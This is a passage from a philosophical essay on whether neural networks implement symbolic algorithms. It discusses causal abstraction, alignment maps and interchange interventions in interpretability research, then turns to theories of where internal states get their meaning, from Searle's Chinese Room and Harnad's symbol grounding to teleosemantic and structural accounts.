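The remaining objection is that a systematic network merely implements symbols. Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, divides this objection into two claims. He accepts that thoughts have parts that combine as words do in a sentence, but rejects the claim that thinking consists of operations on those parts. The tensor product network fits the first claim but not the second. He says one algorithm implements another only if it is a more detailed version of it with the same inputs and outputs. He thinks the most interesting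 networks never meet this condition, because taking structures apart and recombining them is a tiny part of what distributed vectors can be used for. He cites the success of deep learning as strong evidence.

"Never" is surely too strong, because a network that usually works in some other way could still carry out a symbolic algorithm on a particular task. We can't tell from a network's success how it succeeds, so we have to look inside it.

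### How language models keep track of who has what

Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger (2025) have now done this for binding in *Mixing Mechanisms*, which studies how language models answer questions about lists of facts such as "Ann loves pie". To say who loves pie, the model has to have connected Ann with pie and not with another food. Earlier work on short lists had found that models use position, so if "pie" is in the third fact, they answer with the name in the third fact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that this becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists, where the models also rely on two other mechanisms. One finds the name through the word "pie", and the other uses a direct pointer to the name. The mixture was similar across nine models and ten tasks, and a simple algorithm with all three mechanisms matched the models' predictions about 95% of the time.

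These mechanisms aren't tied to Ann or to pie, so they are more general than memorised associations. But they don't look much like the roles in Smolensky's example or the addresses in a computer's memory, since a computer retrieves an item from the middle of a list as reliably as one from the end. The algorithm that fits these models is a kind of symbolic description, but it has to include how reliable each mechanism is at each position.

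A second experiment found something closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière trained a transformer on short programs in which each line set a variable equal to a number or to another variable. To find a variable's value, the model had to trace as many as four links and ignore irrelevant chains of assignments. At first it output random numbers. It then learned a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and only later a method that followed the chains. Interventions on the activations showed that the trained model used the vectors passing between its layers as a memory, and that particular attention components moved values from one place in the text to another.

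Training produced something in this network that works like a memory with addresses, although nobody had built one in. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly call the network at its final stage an implementation of symbols, at least for this task, which consisted of symbolic programs. That description would have been wrong earlier in training, when the network had the same architecture and already got some answers right by using a shortcut.

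## When a network can be said to carry out an algorithm

For a network to carry out an algorithm, the algorithm's steps must correspond to something in the network's activations, and the correspondence must hold when a researcher changes those activations. Giving the same answers as the algorithm is not enough. Geiger and colleagues spell this out using *causal abstraction*, a concept from research on how a coarse causal description can be true of a system that also has a much more detailed one.

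### Intervening and translating

Both the network and the algorithm are sets of variables, each of which gets its value from earlier ones by a fixed rule. An alignment map translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Suppose we want to know what would happen if some variable had a different value. We can change the network's activations, let the network finish its run, and translate the result. Or we can translate the change first, make it in the algorithm, and let the algorithm finish. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both routes always lead to the same result. With τ for the translation of states and ω for the translation of interventions, this means that, for every permitted intervention *i*:

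τ(Run(network after *i*)) = Run(algorithm after ω(*i*))

Changing nothing counts as an intervention, so the two must also agree on ordinary runs.

Most experiments use *interchange interventions*. Researchers run the network on one input (the source), record part of its state, and insert that part into a run on another input (the base). This uses only values that the network can produce by itself, though sometimes in combinations that it never produces.

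### Two pairs and three gates

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs, and "no" otherwise. The correct answer is "yes" for a pair of circles and a pair of stars, and also for a circle with a square and a moon with a star. It is "no" for a pair of circles and a moon with a star. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons and some other species have not managed it. Some researchers have argued that the task requires symbols.

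Write the four objects as x1 to x4, each 0 or 1. The obvious algorithm has three equality gates. B1 is 1 if x1 = x2, B2 is 1 if x3 = x4, and the answer C is 1 if B1 = B2. Geiger and colleagues also give a small network for the same task, with two hidden layers of four units:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
- k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) and k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
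- k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2) and k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)
- y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99 × k3 − 0.99 × k4)

The sum h1 + h2 is the absolute difference between x1 and x2, and h3 + h4 is the absolute difference for the second pair. The translation sets B1 to 1 if h1 = h2, B2 to 1 if h3 = h4, and C to 1 if y is 0. The units k1 to k4 do not correspond to anything in the algorithm. Each row of the table covers four of the sixteen possible inputs.

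| First pair, second pair | h1 + h2, h3 + h4 | k1, k2, k3, k4 | Sum before the last ReLU | y | C from the network | C from the gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same, same | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| different, same | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| same, different | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| different, different | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

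(At least one copy of the paper prints the last two weights as 0.99 without the minus sign. The bottom row would then give 1.98, and the network would get two mixed pairs wrong.)

In one interchange intervention, the base input is (1, 1, 0, 1), which has a matching pair and a mixed one, so the answer is 0. The source input is (1, 0, 0, 0), which sets h1 to 1 and h2 to 0. When we insert these values into the base run, both pairs of hidden units register a difference, y falls from 0.01 to 0, and the network's answer becomes 1. The same intervention in the algorithm changes B1 from 1 to 0. Since B2 is already 0, the algorithm's answer becomes 1 too. The network and the algorithm also agree after every other swap, because an input can only set h1 and h2 to (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the later units depend only on their sum, so every swap falls under one of the four rows.

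The match fails for values that no input produces. If we set h1 and h2 both to 1 and leave h3 and h4 at 0, the translation maps both pairs to "same", and the algorithm outputs 1. But y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so the network outputs 0. Geiger and colleagues therefore let a translation be undefined for some states. This makes their condition weaker than Chalmers's, which covers every combination of values.

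### Variables spread over many units

The network above keeps each variable in its own pair of units, but trained networks rarely do. In earlier work, Geiger and other researchers trained a network on the two-pairs task and found no groups of units that matched B1 and B2. They did find a match after rotating the space of a layer's activations.

Rotating the activation space can help because a single unit may hold a mixture of variables. Suppose two units hold U − V and U + V. A base input with U = 1 and V = 0 gives the activations (1, 1), and a source input with U = 0 and V = 1 gives (−1, 1). We want to give the base run the source's U while keeping its own V. Copying the first unit's value from the source run changes both variables, and copying the second unit's value changes neither. But U is half the sum of the units, and V is half the difference we get by subtracting the first unit from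 the second. Rotating the space by 45 degrees and rescaling it gives us U and V as separate coordinates. We can then set U to 0, leave V at 0, and convert back to the activations (0, 0).

*Distributed alignment search* tries to find such a rotation automatically. A researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of rotated coordinates for each variable. Training then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to try to make swapping a variable's coordinates between two runs change the network's output in the same way that swapping the variable changes the algorithm's output. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, describes a version that learns only the few directions belonging to one variable. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of new interventions after which the network gives the output that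 the algorithm predicts.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

The definition of causal abstraction does not require an alignment map to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible map and proved that, under five assumptions, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task.

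In a small example of the proof, the task is to say whether two binary digits are the same. The algorithm copies the first digit into a variable F and then compares F with the second digit. The network can be any that answers correctly on all four inputs and has a layer where each input produces a different activation vector. Our map numbers these vectors and outputs each vector's number twice.

| Input | Translated vector | F | Answer |
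|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | alike |
| 0, 1 | (2, 2) | 0 | unlike |
| 1, 0 | (3, 3) | 1 | unlike |
| 1, 1 | (4, 4) | 1 | alike |

We look up F from the first number, where 1 and 2 mean F = 0 and 3 and 4 mean F = 1. The second number is a spare copy that still identifies the input. If we take F from the input (1, 0) and insert it into a run on (0, 0), we get the translated vector (3, 1). No input produces this vector, so we can choose which activations it translates back into. With F = 1 and a second digit of 0, the algorithm would answer "unlike", so we pick an unused activation vector that makes the rest of the network answer "unlike". After we do the same for the other eleven mixed vectors, the network passes every interchange test. It passes even if its later layers never compare two digits, because we made the comparison ourselves when we built the map.

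The five assumptions guarantee that this trick always works:

- *One can list the possible inputs*, as one can list all texts or all digital images of a given size. The runs and mixtures then use up only a listable infinity of activation vectors. There are more real-valued vectors than any list can contain, so unused ones never run out.
- *Different inputs produce different vectors in every layer.* Otherwise the map could not identify the input. The tiny exclusive-or network breaks this assumption, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give the hidden vector (1, 0). No map could find the value of x1 there.
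- *Some vector in each layer leads to each possible answer.* Mixed vectors need somewhere to go.
- *The network is large enough.* It must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare unit in each layer.
- *The network solves the task.* The map has no effect on runs without interventions, so network and algorithm must already agree there.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are mild. They prove, for example, that an untrained transformer with real-valued weights and activations almost certainly satisfies the second one. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the theorem describes an idealised network.

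Geiger and colleagues compare the result to Putnam's argument about the rock and consider the result even stronger. Chalmers replied to Putnam that the rock would have behaved wrongly under other conditions. That reply doesn't work here, because the maps in the theorem give the right answers under those conditions too, at least for interchange interventions. Chalmers's requirement that each variable have its own region of the system would still exclude these maps, since they mix a whole layer together. But a rotation also mixes a whole layer, so the requirement would also exclude the rotation-based alignments that researchers accept. The theorem is narrower than Putnam's claim in one respect, because it covers only algorithms that compute the same function as the network, while Putnam's rock was supposed to implement every automaton that takes no input.

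### Aligning algorithms with networks that cannot do the task

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They compared a map that leaves the units as they are, rotations, and flexible non-linear maps made from reversible neural networks.

On the two-pairs task, the network had three layers and answered more than 99% of cases correctly. With rotations, accuracy for the three-gate algorithm was much lower in the third layer than in the first two. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the drop under rotations was no longer evidence of where the network computes the two equalities. The results followed the same pattern for an algorithm that computes only the first equality and does the rest in one step. For a third algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer, accuracy stayed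 near 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the layers contained the first object but that the trained map was too small to use it.

They then tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most flexible map still reached over 80% accuracy with the three-gate algorithm.

The result was even clearer with language models. A typical sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends "Kristi gave it to", and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm outputs the name that occurs only once, using one inner variable that records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. Sutter and colleagues used models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. Yet the non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. They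 also aligned it, less accurately, with the trained models of 31 million and 70 million weights, which cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the activations of these small models become too similar in direction late in training for the map to extract the necessary information.

A network can have high interchange intervention accuracy for an algorithm even if it can't do the task the algorithm solves. The metric measures outputs after an intervention, and the map partly determines which activations the rest of the network then receives. A flexible map can learn the task itself and produce activations that lead to the right name.

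Training reduced how flexible the map had to be. The model with 410 million weights began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers was almost perfect even when the model's weights were still random. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and a linear map was close to perfect only for the fully trained model. So something about the trained network does fit the algorithm, but we can't tell this from a perfect score with a flexible map.

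### Many explanations of one small network

Trouble can also come from sources other than flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one candidate explanation meets the usual standards for a mechanistic explanation. They chose networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate. Their main example computes exclusive or with two hidden layers of three units each.

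Méloux and colleagues followed both strategies that researchers use to find an algorithm in a network. In the first, researchers find a part of the network that still gives the right answers after they remove everything else, and then work out what its units do. Méloux and colleagues found 85 such subnetworks and searched for ways to read every unit in each one as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per subnetwork, or about 45,500 in all. In the second strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and look for its variables in the network. For only two candidate algorithms, Méloux and colleagues found 159 places where the variables fitted with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and each algorithm fitted in at least one place. They left out trivial variants that swap 0 and 1.

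As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect fits for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No trained network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect fit. Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working subnetworks.

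Not all of these explanations are rivals. If the same algorithm fits in two places, the network may carry it out twice. Chalmers also allowed that one system could implement several computations. Two different algorithms for the same units are harder to accept when both pass every test, because a researcher who reported only one would have to choose it on grounds other than the tests. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists accept something similar, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics differ in what they posit but predict the same results. They suggest that uniqueness may not matter for predicting or controlling a network, but may matter for understanding it.

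### Allowing only linear maps

The theorem doesn't apply if alignment maps have to be linear. The reason for this restriction doesn't involve meaning. Layers take information from earlier ones through weighted sums, so a later unit can use a linearly encoded variable immediately. Researchers have used linear methods to locate variables in language models for arithmetic, sentiment, syntax and other tasks. In the experiment with names, the linear map's accuracy also followed the model's performance during training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear encoding, but they can't justify the inference formally.

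However, some networks don't encode everything linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the vector along that direction. If a symbol occurs twice, both positions lie on the same line, and no rotation can separate them. In language models, researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged in a helix. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn reply that linearity is about whether features add and scale in the right way, so a linear feature may have several dimensions. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model carries a causal variable non-linearly. The restriction to linear encodings may therefore be right for most language models, but it is a hypothesis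 about how they work, and an alignment search that relies on this hypothesis can't confirm it.

Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use, as *Parasite Features* (2026) shows with the example of a unit that has no effect on anything. Suppose this unit is 1 or −1 depending on some property of the input, and the output depends only on a second quantity, which is 0 in both runs. With the idle unit as the first coordinate and the second quantity as the second, the base run is at (−1, 0) and the source run is at (1, 0). If we give the base run the source's value along the direction halfway between the two axes, we add 1 to both coordinates and move the base run to (0, 1). The output changes because the second quantity has changed, but the network appears to use the property that the idle unit records.

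Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had already warned of similar illusions. Méloux and colleagues report that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that the explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network. That supports the claim that the explanations are useful, but not the claim that the network itself uses the variable.

Requiring linearity does not leave only one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues worked with units and groups of units without rotating them, and still found thousands of explanations for networks with a few units.

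### Charging for complexity

Researchers could allow flexible maps but prefer alignments that achieve their accuracy with simpler ones. This preference would count against alignments of the untrained language models, which required complicated maps. Like the restriction to linear maps, it doesn't require researchers to decide what any state means.

It is hard to decide how heavily to penalise an alignment map for its complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes, since a complex probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the activations. Some tested how much a probe could memorise, others plotted its accuracy against its complexity, and others measured the length of the shortest description of the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues say that this debate was never settled and that alignment maps now raise it again. The theory gives no basis for choosing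 between a two-layer map that gets 95% accuracy and an eight-layer map that gets 100%.

A preference for simple *algorithms* has a similar problem. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node. In their experiments, more than one explanation remained after they kept only the simplest or smallest. A preference for simplicity can exclude absurd alignments, such as the lookup table in the proof, but it helps less in choosing between two short, sensible ones.

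### Bringing in content

We could also choose among alignments by what the network's states represent. If we already knew that some state represented whether the second pair matches, we would prefer an algorithm with a variable for that. Shagrir and Rescorla defend views of this kind about computation in general, and Geiger and colleagues discuss this approach as a possible way to restrict which interventions count.

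The contents of inputs and outputs are not enough to determine which algorithm a network carries out. In the exclusive-or experiment, the meanings of 0 and 1 were already fixed for the inputs and outputs, but tens of thousands of readings remained for the units between them. So the proposal also needs contents for the inner states. Geiger and colleagues would like to derive these from the part each state plays in the algorithm, but that is circular if the contents are then used to choose the algorithm. Anyone who wants content to decide the algorithm must find the inner states' contents another way.

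This is the only one of the remedies that requires meanings inside the network. Those meanings are assigned from outside only if a researcher stipulates them.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence and keep a permissive definition of implementation. They argue that even an alignment with a very strange map can show that a network implements an algorithm, because the map would in principle let someone control the network. But they deny that every such alignment is explanatory. We see only a small sample of a network's behavior, and they argue that a good alignment helps us predict how the network will behave on other inputs and after more training.

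They give an example without a neural network. A device has two inner variables. D1 records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else in the device uses it. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. If we translate D1 as B1, and let B2 be 1 when D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise, then B1 and B2 have the same values as in the three-gate algorithm on every input. Interventions also work if we may replace rules as well as values. For instance, to set B1 to 1, we set D1 to 1 and rewire D2 to check only whether the second pair matches. By the permissive definition, this device implements the three-gate algorithm, although it never compares the two pairs.

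Most people would probably deny that the device works this way. Geiger and colleagues trace this reaction to what we expect from an explanation. Suppose a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she uses three separate comparisons, she should be able to solve the task with shapes and arrows without further practice, because the result of comparing the arrows can replace the result for the faces. We have no reason to expect this of a device that computes the answer from all four inputs in one step.

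For the small ReLU network, a new input can show which of two accounts is right. In the input (0, 1, 0, 200), both pairs are mixed, so the three-gate algorithm outputs 1. The differences are 1 and 200, so y is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, and the network outputs 0. The network actually tests whether neither difference is more than 199 times the other. On inputs of 0s and 1s, that test and the three-gate algorithm always give the same result.

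Some evidence comes from language models. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names. The map's accuracy was low, although such maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names. Jing Huang and colleagues, cited by Geiger and colleagues, used only linear maps and found that locating a model's variables helped to predict how well it would perform on altered versions of a task. One task was to decide whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version gave the price in another currency. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they matched the new input to the procedure they already used.

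Prediction is a better test than linearity because it doesn't assume a particular encoding, and better than simplicity because the network's behavior can show that a prediction is wrong. It doesn't require anyone to say what an inner state means, but someone must decide which new inputs belong to the task. If the ReLU network only ever receives 0s and 1s, its failure on 200 is irrelevant, and the three-gate algorithm is a good account of it. To test the currency task, we also need to know that two differently written prices are both prices. The network's training or use may determine these facts about inputs and outputs, but its weights alone do not.

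Hu and colleagues propose standards for mechanistic claims that would make these tests stricter. A researcher should state which operation a part performs and derive where an intervention should have effects and which later quantities should change or stay the same. These predictions cover more than interchange intervention accuracy, which depends only on the final output. Hu and colleagues also recommend looking for what stays constant across training runs and model sizes. In some studies, the algorithm stayed much the same while the parts that carried it out changed. A researcher could check which of the thousands of explanations for one exclusive-or network recur in networks trained from other random starting weights. Hu and colleagues offer no new experiment, so it is unknown how many explanations their standards would eliminate.

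### Recognising the same algorithm twice

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks work the same way without identifying how they work. They define two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

The test uses variants of each network, made by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It checks whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Activations are similar if a linear map can turn one set into the other. If the two networks share an algorithm, a network should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, which gives a score, called congruity, of 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

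The first test used transformers whose algorithms were already known. They were built from six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 variants of each. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Variants of the same program scored high when compared with each other. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 when compared with each other but only 0.01 when compared with the counting programs, so the score also reflected that some algorithms are more alike than others.

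Sun and Toneva then compared language models on the task with names. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of different sizes solve it in one way and two GPT-2 models in another. The average score was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why.

Researchers can compute these scores without saying what any activation is about, or even naming a variable. But they still have to choose which alignment maps to allow. Sun and Toneva acknowledge, citing the theorem, that if every map counts, almost any network implements almost any algorithm for its task, so asking whether two networks share an algorithm becomes pointless. Their score is informative because it measures similarity with linear maps, so it depends on the same hypothesis about how networks encode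 things. To make the variants, researchers must also know which parts of a network matter for the task, and Méloux and colleagues found that even a very small network may have dozens of subnetworks that would qualify.

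## Where the meaning of internal states comes from

To choose between two algorithms by asking what a network's internal states mean, we need a way to find out what they mean. Some philosophers think a machine's states have meaning only because people assign it to them. Others think that facts about the machine, such as what its states respond to or how it came to have them, can give those states meaning without an interpreter.

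### Searle's Chinese Room

John Searle made the best-known argument for an outside source of meaning in reply to some AI researchers, who had concluded that certain programs understood stories. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote these programs in the 1970s to answer questions about stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People can infer that he didn't eat it, and Schank's programs could answer questions of the same kind.

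Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing a computer program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a book of rules in English. He follows the rules to send back certain Chinese shapes when he receives certain others. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he sends back answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know what they mean.

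The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the narrow version of the argument roughly like this, using Searle's term "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run a program for Chinese without coming to understand Chinese.
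3. So strong AI is false.

Searle also drew a wider conclusion, which is more relevant to neural networks:

1. A program consists only of rules about the shapes of symbols.
2. Thoughts have contents.
3. Rules about shapes are never enough to produce contents.
4. So running a program is never enough to produce thoughts.

Most of the support for the third premise comes from the story about the room. (Chalmers, who finds the premise plausible for LISP symbols, thinks it fails for patterns with internal structure.)

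The most common objection, the *systems reply*, is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and follow them in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. The philosopher David Cole doubts that this defeats the objection. If the questions included "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would not be Searle's and would not express his memories or opinions. If anyone here understands Chinese, it is a different person from Searle, so Searle can't rule that person out by reporting that he doesn't understand Chinese himself. Cole's argument doesn't show that such a person exists.

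For neural networks, whether the symbols in Searle's Chinese room mean anything matters more than whether anyone there understands Chinese. In one sense the symbols do have meaning, because they are Chinese characters. A letter keeps its meaning even when it is copied by a clerk who can't read the language. Searle would say that the letter's meaning comes from the people who write and read the language, and this seems right for letters. It would also be right for the symbols in the room if nothing else connected them with the things they stand for, such as hamburgers.

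Defenders of the *robot reply* therefore propose to add the missing connection by putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its word for hamburger would be connected to hamburgers. Many philosophers at the time were coming to think that meaning depends on such connections. Hilary Putnam, for example, argued that a brain that had always been in a vat could not wonder whether it was in a vat, because nothing would link its word "vat" to vats. Searle answered the robot reply by saying that cameras would only give him more symbols to manipulate. The man in the room would indeed notice only more symbols, but Searle's opponents think that where a symbol comes from can affect its meaning even if nobody in the room knows its origin.

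### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

Harnad has defended Searle against the systems reply, but he thinks a robot might succeed where a computer fails. He compares a computer's symbols to the entries in a Chinese dictionary, as they would appear to someone who knew no language at all. Every definition would lead only to more Chinese words. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A symbol system works by rules about shapes, and the shapes are arbitrary.
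2. We can interpret its symbols systematically, but the interpretation comes from us.
3. What a person's thoughts mean doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation.
4. So thoughts can't be just symbols in such a system. If there are symbols in the mind, their meaning must rest on something other than the fact that someone can interpret them.

Harnad thinks the symbols in a system would be ungrounded even if we could prove that the system had only one possible interpretation, because that interpretation would still be in the interpreter's mind. Ruling out extra interpretations, like those of the gate that was both AND and OR, would therefore not ground the symbols. His requirement for meaning is stricter than the one in the definition of external semantics. If a network's structure allowed only one interpretation, that interpretation would not be external in the defined sense, but Harnad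 would still say that the network didn't mean it.

Harnad proposes connecting some symbols to the world through learned detectors. A system might learn to recognise horses and stripes by sight and attach a name to each. It could then learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes" and recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. Feedback from the world trains the detectors. In Harnad's example, people live on mushrooms, some of which make them slightly ill. They learn to tell these "toadstools" from the safe mushrooms because mistakes leave them sick or hungry. A robot that learned this way would use its symbol CAT to pick out cats whether or not anyone interpreted the symbol.

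Harnad says that grounding is not the same as meaning, and that even a robot with all our abilities might mean nothing by its symbols. He also says it's a mistake to assign semantics to a feature detector, because grounding belongs to symbols in a large system that can combine them. On this view, a researcher who finds a cat detector in an image network hasn't found a state that means "cat".

Harnad considers language models ungrounded because they learned from text. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, he argues that people can learn new words from definitions because they learned other words by acting on things. He cites dictionary research suggesting that about 1,000 words learned directly could be enough to define the rest. A language model has not learned even these this way, and Harnad thinks cameras alone would not help, because grounding also requires doing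 things with what the words refer to. He says language models are "cheating" because they find patterns in an enormous body of text written by grounded people. He repeats the charge in *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs* (2026), where he likens the training text to crib notes.

The charge makes sense as part of his project of explaining how people do what they do. Outside help would spoil a test of that explanation, but it wouldn't show that a network's states lack content. A student who cheats in a geography exam can still write something true about Portugal. To find out whether a network's states have content, we need an account of what gives a state its content. Philosophers have proposed several that don't require an interpreter.

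### Information that the system uses

Smoke carries information about fire even when nobody sees it. One family of theories starts from correlations like this and adds that a state represents something only if a system uses the information it carries. Similarly, Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers need a theory of content to tell which correlations between activations and inputs help to explain the network.

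Jacqueline Harding turned this idea into a guide for experiments in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). She gives three criteria for saying that a state represents some property in a given task:

- The state carries information about the property.
- The system uses this information to perform the task.
- The state could misrepresent the property.

Geiger and colleagues, who include Harding, apply the criteria to the three-gate algorithm for the two-pairs task. Suppose the second pair consists of two faces, each smiling or frowning, and gate B2 is 1 when their inputs match. B2 then carries information about whether the faces have the same expression. The algorithm uses this information, because the answer depends on B2. If both faces are smiling but we set B2 to 0, the answer will be wrong, just as if someone had mistaken one smile for a frown. By these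 criteria, B2 represents "same expression".

A researcher can test the first criterion with a probe and the other two by intervening on the network. With a probe alone, we would have had to conclude that both middle units of the exclusive-or network represented "both inputs are on", although the network used only the information in h2.

The third criterion causes the most trouble. Suppose a network does the two-pairs task almost perfectly, but one pair of faces with different expressions puts it in the state it usually enters for matching expressions, so it gives the wrong answer. We'd like to say that the network misrepresents these faces as having the same expression, but we could also describe it with a slightly different algorithm, in which the inner variable means "same expression, or this one odd pair". This algorithm predicts everything the network does, including the wrong answer,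 and under it the inner state represents the odd pair correctly. If we always preferred the description that fits best, no state would misrepresent anything.

Geiger and colleagues suggest two ways to resolve this difficulty. We might prefer the simpler algorithm because it predicts more in the long run. Or the network might be part of a larger system that treats its answer as a mistake and tends to correct it. The second seems better because it relies on a fact about the network rather than our preference. It also means that something beyond information and present use must determine which responses are mistakes.

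Geiger and colleagues also assume that the inputs stand for shapes and faces and that the output stands for yes or no. They set aside how the inputs and outputs came to have these meanings. If the same inputs had come from traffic lights, B2 would represent that two lights had the same colour. So their account explains only how internal states get their content from inputs and outputs that already have it.

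### What a state was selected for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The usual explanation is that hearts survived in evolution because they pumped blood, not because they made noise. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea use the same idea to explain what internal states represent. Roughly, a state represents whatever it had to correspond to for the system to succeed in the way that kept the system, or the state, in existence. These theories allow for error because a thing can fail to do what it was selected for, just as a diseased heart can fail to pump properly even though pumping is still its function.

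Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), counts learning from feedback as a source of functions alongside natural selection. Neural network training fits this account quite well. In supervised training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If a pattern of activation helps the network answer correctly, training tends to keep and strengthen it. In the example with the odd pair, the right answer during training was "different", so training pushed against the state the network entered. This gives us a reason to call that state a mistake, regardless of which algorithm we find simpler.

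Training adjusts a single network instead of choosing among competing ones, so it may not strictly be selection, but I don't think this matters much for these theories. They require that a state be there because of what it did, which can be true of states in a trained network. It won't be true of every state, since training also leaves by-products that never helped with anything.

The standard objection is that selection doesn't distinguish between things that always occurred together. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its pond are usually flies. Its visual state might represent flies, or food, or anything small, dark and moving. The snaps at flies that kept frogs alive were also snaps at food. Millikan holds that the state represents food, because food is what the rest of the frog needed. Neander holds that it represents something small, dark and moving, because the visual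 system evolved to respond to that.

Networks have the same problem. The small ReLU network for the two-pairs task gave the right answer on 0s and 1s, but gave a wrong answer when one difference was 200 times the other. If that network had come from training on only 0s and 1s, its training history would not determine whether it was meant to compare two equalities or to test whether the two differences were roughly equal in size.

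A defender can reply that a state's content doesn't have to be as specific as the words we use for it. Perhaps the frog's state doesn't distinguish between food and flies, and the problem arises only when we insist on an English word. This seems right, and it would make content less determinate without making it depend on an interpreter. But a researcher who then reported that a network represents *equality* would be claiming more than its training history supports.

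### Structure and role

A map can guide you around a town even if nobody tells you what it was for, because the distances between its marks match the distances between places. Some philosophers think mental states represent things in the same way, because the relations among the states match the relations among the things. Others think a state's content comes from its role, that is, from which states lead to it and which states it leads to. On the strongest version of this view, content consists entirely of that role. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend a view close to this for language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022).

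These theories look promising for neural networks, where researchers often find that similar things have nearby vectors. But they face an objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928 against Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued that we can learn only the structure of the physical world from science, and Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about it.

Suppose a network has three states, a, b and c, and each comes before the next in some order. We think they represent a mouse, a dog and a horse, in order of size. Now take a spoon, a Tuesday and Portugal. We can define a relation that holds between the spoon and Tuesday, between Tuesday and Portugal, and between the spoon and Portugal, and between no other pairs. This relation has exactly the same structure as "smaller than" among the three animals. We can do this with any three things, so if matching structure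 were enough, the three states would represent every trio in the world. All that the structure rules out is a world with fewer than three things. (The theorem about unrestricted alignment maps relies on a similar freedom to define whatever relation one needs.)

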